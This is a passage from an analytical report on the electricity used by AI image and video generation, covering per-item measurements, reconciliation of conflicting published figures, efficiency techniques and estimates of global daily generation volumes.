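Three bodies have proposed common rules. AFNOR, the French standards organisation, published Spec 2314 on "frugal AI" in 2024. It covers a whole system or service over a year, so it gives a total instead of a figure per item. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has a specification called Software Carbon Intensity for AI, which gives figures per unit of output, such as an image. It counts training in the model provider's figure and leaves it out of the consumer's. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has more recently released guidelines called ITU-T L.1801.

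The AFNOR and Green Software Foundation documents largely cover the same hardware, including processors, memory, networking, storage, cooling and the manufacture of the computing equipment. They differ on the choices that affect the result most, such as idle capacity, which the Green Software Foundation's rules cover and AFNOR's don't specify. A company could follow either document and publish quite different numbers for the same clip, which is why the Carbon Trust wants a separate set of rules written for AI video.

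## How much energy does one image or clip take?

A generated picture takes roughly 0.5 to 4 Wh. Published figures for about five seconds of video range from under 4 Wh to nearly 1,000 Wh. Much of that range reflects real differences between models and settings, but some of the best-known figures rest on weak evidence.

### Images

Delavande and colleagues and the Carbon Trust both say generating one image takes 2.9 Wh, the average across the image models that Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell tested in a 2024 study. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, but the Carbon Trust still used it in June 2026, adding 29 per cent for the other computing equipment and the building to reach about 3.8 Wh.

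In May 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published much lower figures for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open image model with 2 billion weights. The chip used 1,141 joules, or 0.32 Wh, to make one 1024 × 1024 pixel image. The magazine doubled this to 0.63 Wh to cover the rest of the data centre. Raising the number of denoising steps to 50 roughly doubled the energy, to 1.2 Wh. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley quotes these figures and admits having assumed 3 Wh an image in earlier posts.

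Chung and colleagues compared seven open image models in January 2026, counting only the chip's energy. The models had between 0.6 and 12 billion weights and ran 20 to 50 steps. The model with the highest energy use per image used 20 times as much as the one with the lowest, a wider gap than the ninefold difference between 2.9 and 0.32 Wh. Model size did not reliably predict energy use. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion weights, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it runs 50 steps by default and the larger model runs 28. So when two published figures for "an AI image" differ by a factor of five or ten, the most likely reason is that the researchers tested different models.

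### Clips from open models

Delavande and colleagues ran seven open video models on the same H100 GPU, each at its default settings. The energy per clip includes the GPU, CPU and memory, while the last column covers only the GPU.

| Model | Steps | Frame size | Frames (length) | Energy per clip | Chip energy per megapixel-frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 16 (1.6 s) | 0.14 Wh | 0.03 Wh |
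| LTX-Video | 40 | 512 × 704 | 121 (5.0 s) | 3.7 Wh | 0.07 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 49 (6.1 s) | 9.7 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 49 (6.1 s) | 25 Wh | 1.3 Wh |
| Mochi-1-preview | 64 | 480 × 848 | 84 (2.8 s) | 52 Wh | 1.3 Wh |
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion weights | 50 | 720 × 1280 | 81 (5.4 s) | 90 Wh | 1.1 Wh |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion weights | 50 | 720 × 1280 | 81 (5.4 s) | 415 Wh | 4.8 Wh |

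Wan's clip (bottom row) takes nearly 3,000 times as much energy as AnimateDiff's (top row), but few people would call the two clips the same product. Wan's has 18 times as many pixels and takes 12.5 times as many steps, which together account for a factor of about 220. The remaining factor of 14 comes from the model itself, mainly its size and the extra computation that attention needs on a longer clip.

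Chung and colleagues' range of 7 to 320 Wh a clip comes from five video models on Nvidia's B200, again counting only the chip's energy. HunyuanVideo used the most, 322 Wh for 129 frames at 720p. That is about four times as much as the large Wan model, which therefore used about 80 Wh.

That looks like a contradiction, since Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh at the chip for the same Wan model. The difference is resolution. Chung and colleagues ran Wan at 480 × 832 pixels, and Delavande and colleagues ran it at 720 × 1280. If both clips had 81 frames, the smaller one has 33,150 tokens against 76,500, and the rule from the operation counts predicts 23 per cent of the energy:

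0.23 × 360 Wh ≈ 82 Wh

The match is slightly closer than expected, because the rule describes the smaller Wan model and the chips and software differed. Still, two research groups with separate set-ups agree when the frame size is the same, so the open-model figures are probably sound for the settings they cover.

One measurement from real work comes from the Carbon Trust, which studied a visual-effects studio that changed the background of a scene for a streaming series. The studio made 1,450 clips at 720p and 24 frames per second on its own workstations, which used 794 kWh over 2,935 hours, or about 550 Wh and two hours per clip. The Carbon Trust's model gives 494 Wh, including cooling, for an eight-second clip from a cloud service at the same settings. The length of the studio's clips is unknown, so the agreement could be partly luck, but it suggests that several hundred watt-hours is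 realistic for professional clips from open models.

The often-repeated claim that one clip takes as much energy as 30 images comes from Delavande and colleagues, who divided 90 Wh for a clip by 2.9 Wh for an image. But a clip from the small Wan model takes as much chip energy as about 250 images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

### The CogVideoX conflict

The most widely quoted figure for a clip comes from the same *MIT Technology Review* article, in which James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart reported that a five-second clip from CogVideoX, an open model, took about 3.4 million joules (944 Wh). Delavande and colleagues measured 25 Wh for a CogVideoX clip, which is 37 times less.

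Most of the gap disappears once the versions are separated. The magazine tested two. It described the older one, released in August 2024, as grainy and limited to eight frames per second, and gave it 109,000 joules, or 30 Wh. Delavande and colleagues also ran an eight-frames-per-second version, with 5 billion weights, and their 25 Wh is close to that. (The magazine called the newer model larger, so its older one may have been the version with 2 billion weights, for which Delavande and colleagues measured only 9.7 Wh. In that case the magazine's readings were already high.)

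The 944 Wh belongs to a version released three months later, which makes 16 frames per second at a higher resolution. This fits CogVideoX 1.5 5B, which Chung and colleagues ran at 768 × 1360 pixels. Five seconds at that rate is about 81 frames, so the newer clip has about five times as many pixels as the one Delavande and colleagues made. How much more energy it should take depends on how steeply energy grows:

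| If energy grows | Increase | Predicted energy |
|---|---|---|
| in proportion to pixels | 5 times | 126 Wh |
| by the rule for Wan | 15 times | 380 Wh |
| with the square of pixels | 25 times | 630 Wh |

Version, resolution and frame count can therefore explain much of the difference, but even under the steepest assumption the magazine's number is 50% higher than it should be.

Masley called the figure wild at the time, was "worried something might be off", and later added that many people had written in to doubt it. One reader pointed out that CogVideoX's developers say the newer version takes about 550 seconds on an H100 to make a five-second clip. At 700 W, that is 107 Wh. Another reader reasoned that an 80-frame clip should take about as much energy as 80 stills. The magazine's high-quality picture took 1.2 Wh and had almost exactly as many pixels as one of these frames, so 80 of them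 would take 98 Wh.

The later measurements support the objectors. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, CogVideoX 1.5 used between 80 Wh and 322 Wh of chip energy, the figures for the large Wan model and HunyuanVideo. If the magazine doubled its chip reading for video, as it did for images, the chip used 472 Wh. If it didn't, the chip and whatever else the magazine measured used 944 Wh. Both figures are higher than Chung and colleagues found for any model they tested.

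The remaining possible explanation is the hardware and software set-up. At 700 W, a chip takes 40 minutes to use 472 Wh and 81 minutes to use 944 Wh, while the developers quote a run of nine minutes. An older chip would take longer, as would software that keeps moving parts of the model in and out of the chip's memory because the whole model doesn't fit. Either might be the cause here, but the published account doesn't give enough information to tell.

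The choice of per-clip figure changes the advice people take away. The magazine estimated that someone who asks a chatbot 15 questions, makes ten images and tries a five-second video three times would use 2.9 kWh. Masley calculated that the videos account for 98 per cent of this and complained that the article never says so. If each clip takes 214 Wh instead (the 107 Wh from the developers' timing, doubled using the magazine's method), the total falls to about 0.7 kWh. Video would still account for 94 per cent, so Masley's complaint applies with either figure.

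### What commercial developers disclose

None of these tests covers Google's, OpenAI's or ByteDance's video tools. Journalists, like the Carbon Trust, have had little success getting data from the developers. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all declined to give *MIT Technology Review* useful numbers. Luccioni created the AI Energy Score ranking partly to fill this gap, but it can rank a closed model only if the developer opts in, and few have.

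Disclosure is scarce for text models too. The Carbon Trust cites an analysis of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, which found that in May 2025, 84 per cent of usage went to models with no environmental disclosure and 2 per cent to models whose developers had published figures directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but nobody outside the company knows what kind of query he meant or which equipment the figure covers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide information on energy consumption. This may eventually help, but calculating the energy per clip from a model's total would also require the number of clips.

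### Working backwards from chip time

Without data from the developers, people have tried to estimate the energy used to generate a commercial clip from the chip time it takes. The usual figure for Sora 2, the video model OpenAI released in 2025, is 40 GPU-minutes for a ten-second clip.

People have repeated this figure without its source. *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026) gives it, along with a cost of $1.30 per clip, and cites no source for either. *Every Sora AI video burns 1 Kilowatt hour*, a newsletter post by Reclaimed Systems, traces it to the analyst Deepak Mathivanan, who consulted AJ Kourabi of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Windows Central, a technology news site, quotes the original passage from *Forbes*, in which Mathivanan's analysis "assumes" about 40 minutes of total GPU time, or eight to ten minutes on four GPUs, at a rental price of just under $2 an hour. The number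 is therefore an informed assumption by people outside OpenAI, not a measurement.

The arithmetic from there is short. Forty minutes on an H100 at its full 700 W is

700 W × 2/3 h ≈ 467 Wh

at the chip. Eight minutes on four chips would be 32 GPU-minutes, or 373 Wh. Adding the rest of the server and the building at 1.3 to 2 times the chip's energy brings the 467 Wh to between about 610 and 930 Wh. Reclaimed Systems rounds this kind of estimate to 1 kWh per clip, which implies 1.5 kW for every chip, or just over twice its maximum draw.

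*Forbes* checked the $1.30 cost estimate against the $1 that OpenAI charged developers for a ten-second Sora 2 clip. If OpenAI made no profit at that price, the estimate looks about right, but its profit margin is unknown. A company launching a product may well charge less than its cost, or it may run the model for far less money than outsiders suppose and keep the difference. The *Wall Street Journal* later put Sora's losses at up to $1 million a day, according to No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day*, while *Forbes* had used the $1.30 figure to estimate spending of $15 million a day.

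The time users wait gives another rough check. CometAPI, which resells access to video models, tells customers to expect a wait of 30 to 90 seconds for a clip of five to ten seconds. To fit 40 minutes of chip time into that wait, OpenAI would need to spread each clip over 27 to 80 chips. If it used four chips, the clip would take two to six GPU-minutes and 23 to 70 Wh, roughly 7 to 20 times less than the 40-minute estimate. This evidence is weak because a reseller has an interest in quoting short waits, but it is about as good as the evidence for 40 minutes.

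### Working backwards from price

List prices are public, which makes them tempting. CometAPI gives Sora 2's price as $0.10 per second at 720p, and the price of the better version, Sora 2 Pro, as $0.30 per second at 720p or $0.50 at a higher resolution. Suppose that all the money goes on renting H100s at $2 an hour, and that each runs at 700 W:

| Ten-second clip | Price | Chip time the price would buy | Chip energy |
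|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, 720p | $1.00 | 30 minutes | 350 Wh |
| Sora 2 Pro, 720p | $3.00 | 90 minutes | 1,050 Wh |
| Sora 2 Pro, 1024p | $5.00 | 150 minutes | 1,750 Wh |

Google cut the price of a ten-second clip from $1.00 to $0.70 in November. The method's energy estimate would therefore fall from 350 to 245 Wh, even if Google had changed nothing except the price.

Price is also a poor guide to energy use because electricity is a small part of the cost. If electricity costs 8 cents per kWh, an H100 at full power uses less than 6 cents' worth an hour, about 3 per cent of the rent. Most of the rest pays for the chip, the building and the rental company's profit. A shortage of chips could double the price of a clip without changing the energy it takes.

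The Carbon Trust had to use prices to estimate the energy of AI upscaling, in which a model enlarges a finished clip to a higher resolution. It took one service's price of $0.10 per megapixel-second (a million pixels of picture for one second), worked out how many text tokens the same money would buy at $5 to $15 per million, and multiplied by the energy used per text token. This gave 3.7 to 22 Wh per megapixel-second. Upscaling an eight-second clip to 2160p might therefore take between 240 and 1,470 Wh, or from half to three times the energy of generating the 720p original. The Carbon Trust expects upscaling to take less energy than generation because the model starts from existing footage. The high end of its estimate doesn't fit that expectation, which is a reason to distrust the method.

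### Ten phone charges

On 26 June 2026 Wang Hongzhi, head of China's National Energy Administration, said at a government press conference that generating five seconds of high-definition video uses as much electricity as charging ten mobile phones. TMTPost's *国家能源局：AI生成5秒钟高清视频用电量相当于给10部手机充电，将强化算电协同部署*, a Chinese news item based on the administration's statement, does not name the model, specify a resolution beyond "high-definition" or cite a study for the comparison. Wang used the comparison to illustrate how AI is increasing electricity demand.

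A modern phone battery holds roughly 15 to 20 Wh, so Wang's ten charges come to 150 to 200 Wh, or somewhat more with charger losses. The small Wan model uses 112 to 139 Wh for a 720p clip, including the server and cooling, and the large one uses several times as much. Wang's figure falls between the two, so it is plausible. Officials may have taken it from tests of a Chinese model or from a rounded estimate in the press. Until someone publishes its basis, it can't count as independent evidence for the other figures.

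### Which figure to use

The ranges below include the energy used to run the model, the server and the building's cooling, but not the energy used for training. Where a source measured only the chip, its figure is multiplied by 1.3 to 2 to account for everything else.

| Item | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| One image, about 1 megapixel | 0.5 Wh | 4 Wh |
| Five-second clip, about 480p | 5 Wh | 150 Wh |
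| Five-second clip, 720p | 50 Wh | 700 Wh |

For images, the low end of the range applies to a compact model, such as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, running about 25 steps. The high end applies to the older models behind the 2.9 Wh average. A very large model or a 4K image could use more energy than that.

A small model designed for speed, like LTX-Video, uses 5 Wh for a 480p clip, although LTX-Video's published energy use and running time don't agree. The large Wan model uses 150 Wh for a 480p clip at 50 steps. At 720p, it uses 700 Wh when run on public code with no special optimisation.

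The 50 Wh entry for 720p is the least certain. It is scaled down to five seconds from the outside estimate of 102 Wh for an eight-second clip from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5. It applies to heavily optimised models, which free tools with millions of users are likely to run, so those tools probably belong in the lower half of the range. The best commercial models could fall in the upper half, because they may be much bigger than any model researchers can download, and many of them also generate sound, which Delavande and colleagues did not measure.

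A reasonable estimate for a five-second clip at 720p is 100 to 200 Wh, though the true value for a particular product may be several times lower or higher. A figure of 1 kWh per clip is too high for that length and resolution, but the Carbon Trust's model gives 2.4 kWh for an eight-second clip at 1080p and 24 frames per second, generated with the small version of Wan using all 50 steps.

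## How fast is the energy per item falling, and where does the saving go?

Researchers can now make a five-second clip with an open model for about a hundredth of the energy that the same model needed in 2025. Commercial services have probably not cut their energy use as much. Moving from five-second clips at 480p to ten-second clips at 1080p cancels a tenfold efficiency gain, even on the most favourable assumptions.

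### Running the network less often

The largest saving comes from cutting the number of passes through the denoising network. The first diffusion models took 1,000 steps, according to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, a survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026). Better numerical techniques cut that to tens of steps without retraining. With fewer than ten, the picture visibly degrades unless developers retrain the model.

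This retraining is called distillation. In one version, developers train a copy of the model (the student) to do in one step what the original (the teacher) does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so four rounds take a model from 64 steps to 4. A related method removes the second pass that classifier-free guidance requires. The student receives the guidance strength as an input and learns to produce the combined result directly.

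Applied to the small Wan model's standard clip, which took 78.8 Wh at the chip, the arithmetic is:

before: 50 steps × 2 passes = 100 passes, 78.8 Wh

after: 4 steps × 1 pass = 4 passes, 78.8 × 4/100 ≈ 3.2 Wh

That is a 25-fold saving, a factor of 12.5 from using fewer steps multiplied by a factor of 2 from removing guidance. The saving from fewer steps is well supported, because Delavande and colleagues found that energy scaled with the number of steps to within 2 per cent. The saving from removing guidance varies more. When Iyengar and colleagues measured two image models at 256 × 256 pixels, the extra pass that guidance requires doubled the energy use of one but added only about a fifth to a quarter to that of the other.

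The text encoder and the decoder still run once per clip, however few steps there are. If they used 1 per cent of the original energy (an invented figure), going from 100 passes to four would cut energy use 20-fold instead of 25-fold. Because their share of the energy grows as the number of passes falls, developers of fast systems often use a smaller decoder too.

### Making each pass cheaper

Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens. In one design, the program groups neighbouring tokens into small cubes and compares the cubes' averages. It then compares each cube in detail with only the most relevant tenth of the others, and uses a coarse summary of the rest. *VSA* (2025) reports that skipping 91 per cent of the comparisons cut the small Wan model's denoising time from 31 seconds to 18, a 1.7-fold speedup. The speedup is limited because attention scores account for only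 about 61 per cent of the arithmetic for a clip of that size (some 23,000 tokens). Removing nine-tenths of them could make the model at most 2.3 times faster, though larger clips gain more.

Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. In *JetDiffusion*, Wu, Min and colleagues (2026) timed the attention computation of the 14-billion-weight Wan model with each technique separately and then with both. They ran the tests on a home-computer graphics card (the RTX 5090) and a data-centre chip (the GB300).

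| Attention method | RTX 5090 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 16-bit | 547 ms | 79 ms |
| Full attention, low precision | 150 ms (3.7×) | 46 ms (1.7×) |
| Sparse attention, 16-bit | 88 ms (6.2×) | 14 ms (5.7×) |
| Both | 18 ms (30×) | 10 ms (8×) |

The same technique gives a 30-fold speedup on one chip and an 8-fold speedup on the other. The difference is partly because the comparison on the RTX 5090 used an older attention program. Both figures leave out the rest of the network, so the whole model speeds up by less.

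Caching stores results from one denoising step and reuses them in the next, which works because neighbouring steps are similar. Wan's developers made generation up to 1.62 times as fast this way, but moving the stored results in and out of memory takes time. *CODA* (2026), which describes a design for small devices, reports that simple caching speeds up generation only modestly but often saves more energy than time, because the processor does less work while it waits. Caching probably adds little to a distilled model, since four widely spaced steps have much less in common than fifty closely spaced ones.

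A newer approach uses a small model for some of the steps. In *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing*, Munir, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of the large and small Wan models at every step. The predictions differed most at the start, where the layout takes shape, and at the end, where the fine detail appears. Using the small model for 30 of the 50 steps, mostly in the middle, cut the chip's energy use by 49 per cent, or 54 Wh per clip at 480 × 832 pixels. Human raters had no consistent preference between these clips and those made by the large model alone.

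This test is also a useful check on the others, because most of these researchers time their models and don't measure energy. Here time fell by 49 per cent as well. But on models already distilled to three or four steps, the same technique cut energy by 46 to 54 per cent and time by 54 to 63 per cent. So a speed-up is a good guide to the energy saved on long runs, but slightly overstates it on short runs.

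The last method is to generate a low-resolution clip and enlarge it, and the saving has to be estimated. In its 2026 study of AI video, the Carbon Trust scaled up measurements by Delavande and colleagues and estimated that an eight-second 1080p clip from the small Wan model takes about 2,400 Wh. Generating the clip at 720p takes 494 Wh, and enlarging it to 1080p would add 60 to 370 Wh, so the total would be roughly a quarter to a third as much. The enlargement figure is the weakest number here because it is estimated from prices.

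### Putting the savings together

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TurboDiffusion*, combined three-step distillation, 90 per cent sparse attention and 8-bit arithmetic. They timed the generation of five-second clips on an RTX 5090 and compared the results with those of the original code and FastVideo, which also uses three steps.

| Model and size | Original | FastVideo | TurboDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
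| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion weights, 480p | 184 s | 5.3 s (35×) | 1.9 s (97×) |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion weights, 720p | 4,767 s | 72.6 s (66×) | 24 s (199×) |

These times cover only denoising. The FastVideo team has since released FastWan-QAD (June 2026), which it says makes a five-second clip in 1.8 seconds on the same card. JetDiffusion (Wu and colleagues, November 2026) runs the large model 273 times faster than the original on the RTX 5090 and 119 times faster on the GB300. *SparkDiffusion* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 265 times on one chip.

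These multiples depend heavily on the starting point. The large Wan model needs 4,767 seconds on the RTX 5090 but took 1,875 on the H100 that Delavande and colleagues used, probably because the model doesn't fit in the 5090's smaller memory. Comparing energy is fairer. At the 5090's rated maximum of 575 W, TurboDiffusion's 24 seconds would use 3.8 Wh, against 360 Wh measured on the H100 for a clip of the same size. That is a 94-fold saving, about half the advertised figure.

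Quality seems to hold up, with some exceptions. On VBench, an automated benchmark for generated video, Wu and colleagues scored the original small Wan model at 79.7 and their compressed version at 82.7. FastWan-QAD scored 77.9. A compressed model would not normally beat the one it learned from, so the scores probably reflect something other than fidelity to the original. Variety may also fall. In tests by Munir and colleagues, using the small model for the first 30 steps kept only 85 per cent of the variety among clips made from the same request, while choosing the steps carefully kept 98 per cent.

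### What better chips contribute

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, from April 2026, estimates that leading AI chips deliver roughly 30 to 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, and notes that the gains are gradually slowing. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes seven to nine years.

Video may not automatically get even that much of a saving. Chung and colleagues found that moving from the H100 to the newer B200 cut the energy for video by only 4 per cent. Part of the B200's advantage comes from fast 4-bit arithmetic, and a model has to be adapted to use it to get the full benefit.

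### Is video keeping pace with text?

The IEA says the energy used per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year, far faster than better chips alone could achieve. It also cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Together with the hardware gain, that gives a yearly reduction of a little under fourfold. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would have to come from how companies run their models, for example by serving more requests at once or sending easy ones to smaller models.

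Elsworth and colleagues at Google report that the energy for the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The model changes included networks that run only a small part of themselves for each prompt, and small models trained to imitate large ones.

Google's way of calculating the median probably makes the fall in energy per prompt look larger than it is. The figure is a single model's average, so if just over half the prompts move from a heavy model to a light one, the median drops at once to the light model's level, even if the other prompts use as much energy as before. The typical user's prompt does use less energy, but the mean, which determines the total, may have fallen by less.

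The nearest equivalent for video is the record of a single open model, the large version of Wan2.1, which took 360 Wh for its standard clip when it came out in early 2025. By December, TurboDiffusion had cut that to about 4 Wh. JetDiffusion is three to four times faster still, which suggests about 1 Wh. That would be a 300-fold fall in under two years, which matches or beats the rate for text.

That rate is a poor guide to future savings, though, because much of the fall came from cutting 100 passes to three, which can only happen once. Cutting three passes to one, as some researchers have done, would save at most another factor of three. The starting point was also unoptimised public code, which no large service would have used.

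There is much less evidence on commercial services. Coignion and colleagues compared outside estimates of the energy used by two of them with what the small Wan model would need on public code. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 used an estimated 28 per cent as much energy as Wan, and Google's Veo 3 used 8.4 per cent. Both may be larger models than the small Wan, in which case their engineers have saved more than this comparison shows. The estimates cover only one point in time, so they give no annual rate of decline.

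Images offer even less, because the best-known figures from 2024 and 2025 come from tests of different models and so can't show a trend.

### Bigger, longer clips

A company that cuts the energy per clip can use less electricity or put the saving into a better product. CogVideoX, an open model, is a clear example of the second. When its developers moved to larger frames and twice the frame rate in late 2024, the chip energy per clip for the 5-billion-weight model rose from about 22 Wh to between 80 and 322 Wh.

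Google similarly raised the length limit for Omni Flash clips from ten seconds to fifteen in November 2026. A maximum-length clip now takes about 2.2 times as much energy as before if the model scales like Wan at 24 frames per second, or 1.5 times as much if its energy grows only in proportion to length. OpenAI sold Sora 2 at 720p alongside a Pro version with a higher resolution.

Suppose a tool that makes five-second clips at 480p (81 frames of 480 × 832 pixels) becomes ten times more efficient, and its owner then raises the quality. The table shows how much more energy each higher-quality clip needs, before counting the tenfold saving. The first column applies the rule for Wan's full attention. The second assumes that the model skips 90 per cent of the attention scores. The third, the best case, assumes that energy grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

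| New clip | Full attention | 90% sparse attention | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, 480p | 3.2× | 2.3× | 2.0× |
| 5 seconds, 720p | 4.4× | 2.9× | 2.3× |
| 5 seconds, 1080p | 20× | 9.2× | 5.2× |
| 10 seconds, 1080p | 74× | 27× | 10× |

If only the length doubles, the new clip still uses a third or less of the old energy. Moving only to 1080p cancels the saving under full attention. Doing both raises the clip's energy to 7.4 times the original under full attention, and to 2.7 times even under sparse attention. Raising the frame rate from 16 to 24 per second would add about half as much again.

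A tool that started from the public code and achieved the full 94-fold saving reported in the lab could make the ten-second 1080p clip for slightly less energy than the old one, even if the new clip would otherwise take 74 times as much energy, the worst case.

Other improvements also use up the saving. A tool that offers four candidate clips per request uses about four times the energy, because batching saves almost nothing for video. Larger models use more energy per pass, and Cosmos 3, one of the systems that Munir and colleagues tested, has 64 billion weights in its largest version, compared with Wan's 14 billion. Some newer tools also generate sound, and neither Delavande and colleagues nor Coignion and colleagues counted the energy this takes.

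The same has happened with text. The IEA estimates that a simple answer takes 0.31 Wh or less at the chip, while an AI agent that reasons through several steps takes about 50 Wh. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) argues that the projected growth in AI's electricity use depends on such new uses, because simple text now takes so little.

In Coignion and colleagues' main scenario, longer and sharper clips would raise the energy per video 20.9-fold between 2026 and 2030, but efficiency gains would limit the increase to 8.8-fold, from 24 to 214 Wh at the chip. They assume both the increase in quality and a rate of software improvement of about 10 per cent a year, which they call arbitrary. That rate looks low beside the lab results. If services that are now about 3.6 times more efficient than public code reached the 97-fold speed-up that Zhang and colleagues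 got from the small Wan model, energy per video would fall about 27-fold, more than enough to offset the 20.9-fold increase.

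## How many images and clips are made, and what do they add up to?

People make roughly a billion images a day with AI tools, and probably tens of millions of clips. Under mid-range assumptions, generating them takes about 2 TWh a year, or 0.4 per cent of the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. The image count comes from company figures and is fairly reliable, but the count of clips, which account for most of the electricity, is much closer to guesswork.

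### Turning totals into daily rates

Companies usually announce a running total since launch, but an annual energy estimate needs a rate. For a new product, dividing the total by the number of days since launch gives that rate. On 18 May 2026 Sam Altman announced that people in India had made more than 1 billion images with ChatGPT Images 2.0, according to Daily Excelsior's *India crosses 1 billion image creation mark on ChatGPT Images 2.0*. OpenAI had released the tool there 27 days earlier, on 21 April, so people made an average of about 37 million images a day.

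For an older product, the same division gives an average over its whole life, which is too low if use is growing. Kling, a video generator from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, is a good example. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* gives a total of more than 600 million videos. Kling launched in June 2024, so that works out at about 1.1 million a day. But the total had stood at only 200 million on 31 July 2025, according to China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). Subtracting one from the other leaves 400 million videos in the last four to five months:

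400 million ÷ 153 days ≈ 2.6 million a day

If Kuaishou took its count at the start of December instead of the end, the interval is 123 days and the rate is 3.3 million a day. With either date, the rate is two to three times the lifetime average.

### Images

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a rate of more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the API, or about 430 million a day. The later figure of 4 billion a week comes to about 570 million a day. Some of the increase may come from counting images made in Codex, which OpenAI didn't mention in September.

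Google has published running totals for Nano Banana, the family of image models in its Gemini app. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report more than 200 million images in the first week and more than 50 billion by May 2026. Glitchwire (2026) puts the total at 5 billion in mid-October 2025. The difference between the last two totals is about 45 billion images over 216 days, or about 210 million a day, which is about seven times the first week's rate.

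Another count of Google's output comes from SynthID, the invisible watermark its tools add to the images and videos they make. Google announced that the number of watermarked items had passed 10 billion in May 2025 and 100 billion on 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land. By 7 October it was over 180 billion (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The rate was therefore about 250 million a day in the year to May 2026 and about 570 million a day after that. Both totals used to calculate the later rate are round numbers reported as "more than", so if Google rounds down to the nearest 10 billion, that rate could be anywhere from 500 to 640 million a day.

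Adding this to OpenAI's figure would probably count some images twice, because other companies use SynthID too. Google's detector also recognises watermarks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*), so the 180 billion may include their images. If it included all of OpenAI's, at 430 million a day, only 140 million a day would be left for Google and everyone else. That is well below Nano Banana's rate the previous winter, even though the Gemini app gained users over the summer. The total therefore probably includes some of OpenAI's images but not all of them.

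Together, Google and OpenAI account for between 700 million and 1.1 billion images a day. The lower figure treats most of the SynthID items as OpenAI's, and the higher one treats them all as Google's. Neither figure includes images from Meta, Midjourney, ByteDance or xAI, or from people who run open models at home. Adding a total for Adobe would count some images twice, because its Firefly studio runs one of OpenAI's image models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio*. Reasonable low, middle and high cases for the whole world are 0.7, 1 and 2 billion images a day.

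These counts include failed attempts. Tucker-Ray and colleagues sampled 2.1 million Gemini conversations that used Nano Banana and found 5.2 million prompts, or about 2.5 per conversation. Some prompts may not have produced a picture, but an estimate based on the pictures people keep or post would probably miss more than half of those they generate.

### Clips

Kling's rate of 2.6 to 3.3 million clips a day is for late 2025, and the only figures for 2026 are for revenue. Kuaishou reported a run rate of $240 million a year for December, and Feng, in *Kuaishou beats estimates as Kling AI video generator’s revenue jumps 300%*, put it at roughly $500 million a few months later. If revenue per clip stayed the same, Kling was by then making 5 to 7 million clips a day. It may have made fewer, since higher prices or a few large customers could also have raised revenue.

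In October 2025, Google said people had made over 230 million videos with Veo 3, which it had released in May. That is about 1.4 million a day. Google has since offered video generation to a far larger audience. In May 2026 it made its Omni model free for adults in YouTube Shorts Remix and the YouTube Create app, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that by July, 40 per cent more people were making videos in the Gemini app each day than in May. Without a starting number, that percentage can't be converted into a count of clips, and it doesn't cover YouTube.

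User numbers give another way to estimate the total. Kling had more than 12 million monthly users in January 2026, according to KrASIA's *Kuaishou's Kling AI tops 12 million MAUs*, which implies about seven clips per user per month. The Gemini app now has over a billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. If one in ten of them made clips at the Kling rate, they would make about 23 million a day, and if all of them did, about 230 million. The higher figure is close to an upper limit for the Gemini app, because people go to Kling to make video and most Gemini users probably never make any.

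These counts leave two large gaps:

- **Clips made through paid interfaces.** Thousands of businesses generate clips by sending requests from their own software to Veo, Kling or Seedance. OpenAI states that its image figure includes requests of this kind. Google's Veo total doesn't separate them, so it is unclear how many it covers.
- **Clips made on people's own machines.** The Carbon Trust's assumptions about how many people run Wan at home, and how often, multiply out to between about 12,000 and 1.2 million clips a day. Even the top of that range is less than half of what Kling alone made in late 2025, though Wan is only one of several open models.

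The low case of 10 million clips a day adds together Kling at its 2026 pace, Google at 2 million and a little for everyone else. The middle case of 40 million assumes that free access in Google's apps has noticeably increased use, and it allows for clips from ByteDance and Meta. The high case is 200 million. All three are at best informed guesses, and the middle one could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

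### Multiplying it out

A billion items a day at 1 Wh each is 1 gigawatt-hour (a million kWh) a day, or 0.365 TWh a year. So the yearly total is

TWh per year = billions of items a day × Wh per item × 0.365

With round numbers, 100 million clips a day would use about 0.04 TWh a year at 1 Wh each and about 3.7 TWh at 100 Wh each. A billion images a day at 3 Wh each would use about 1.1 TWh a year.

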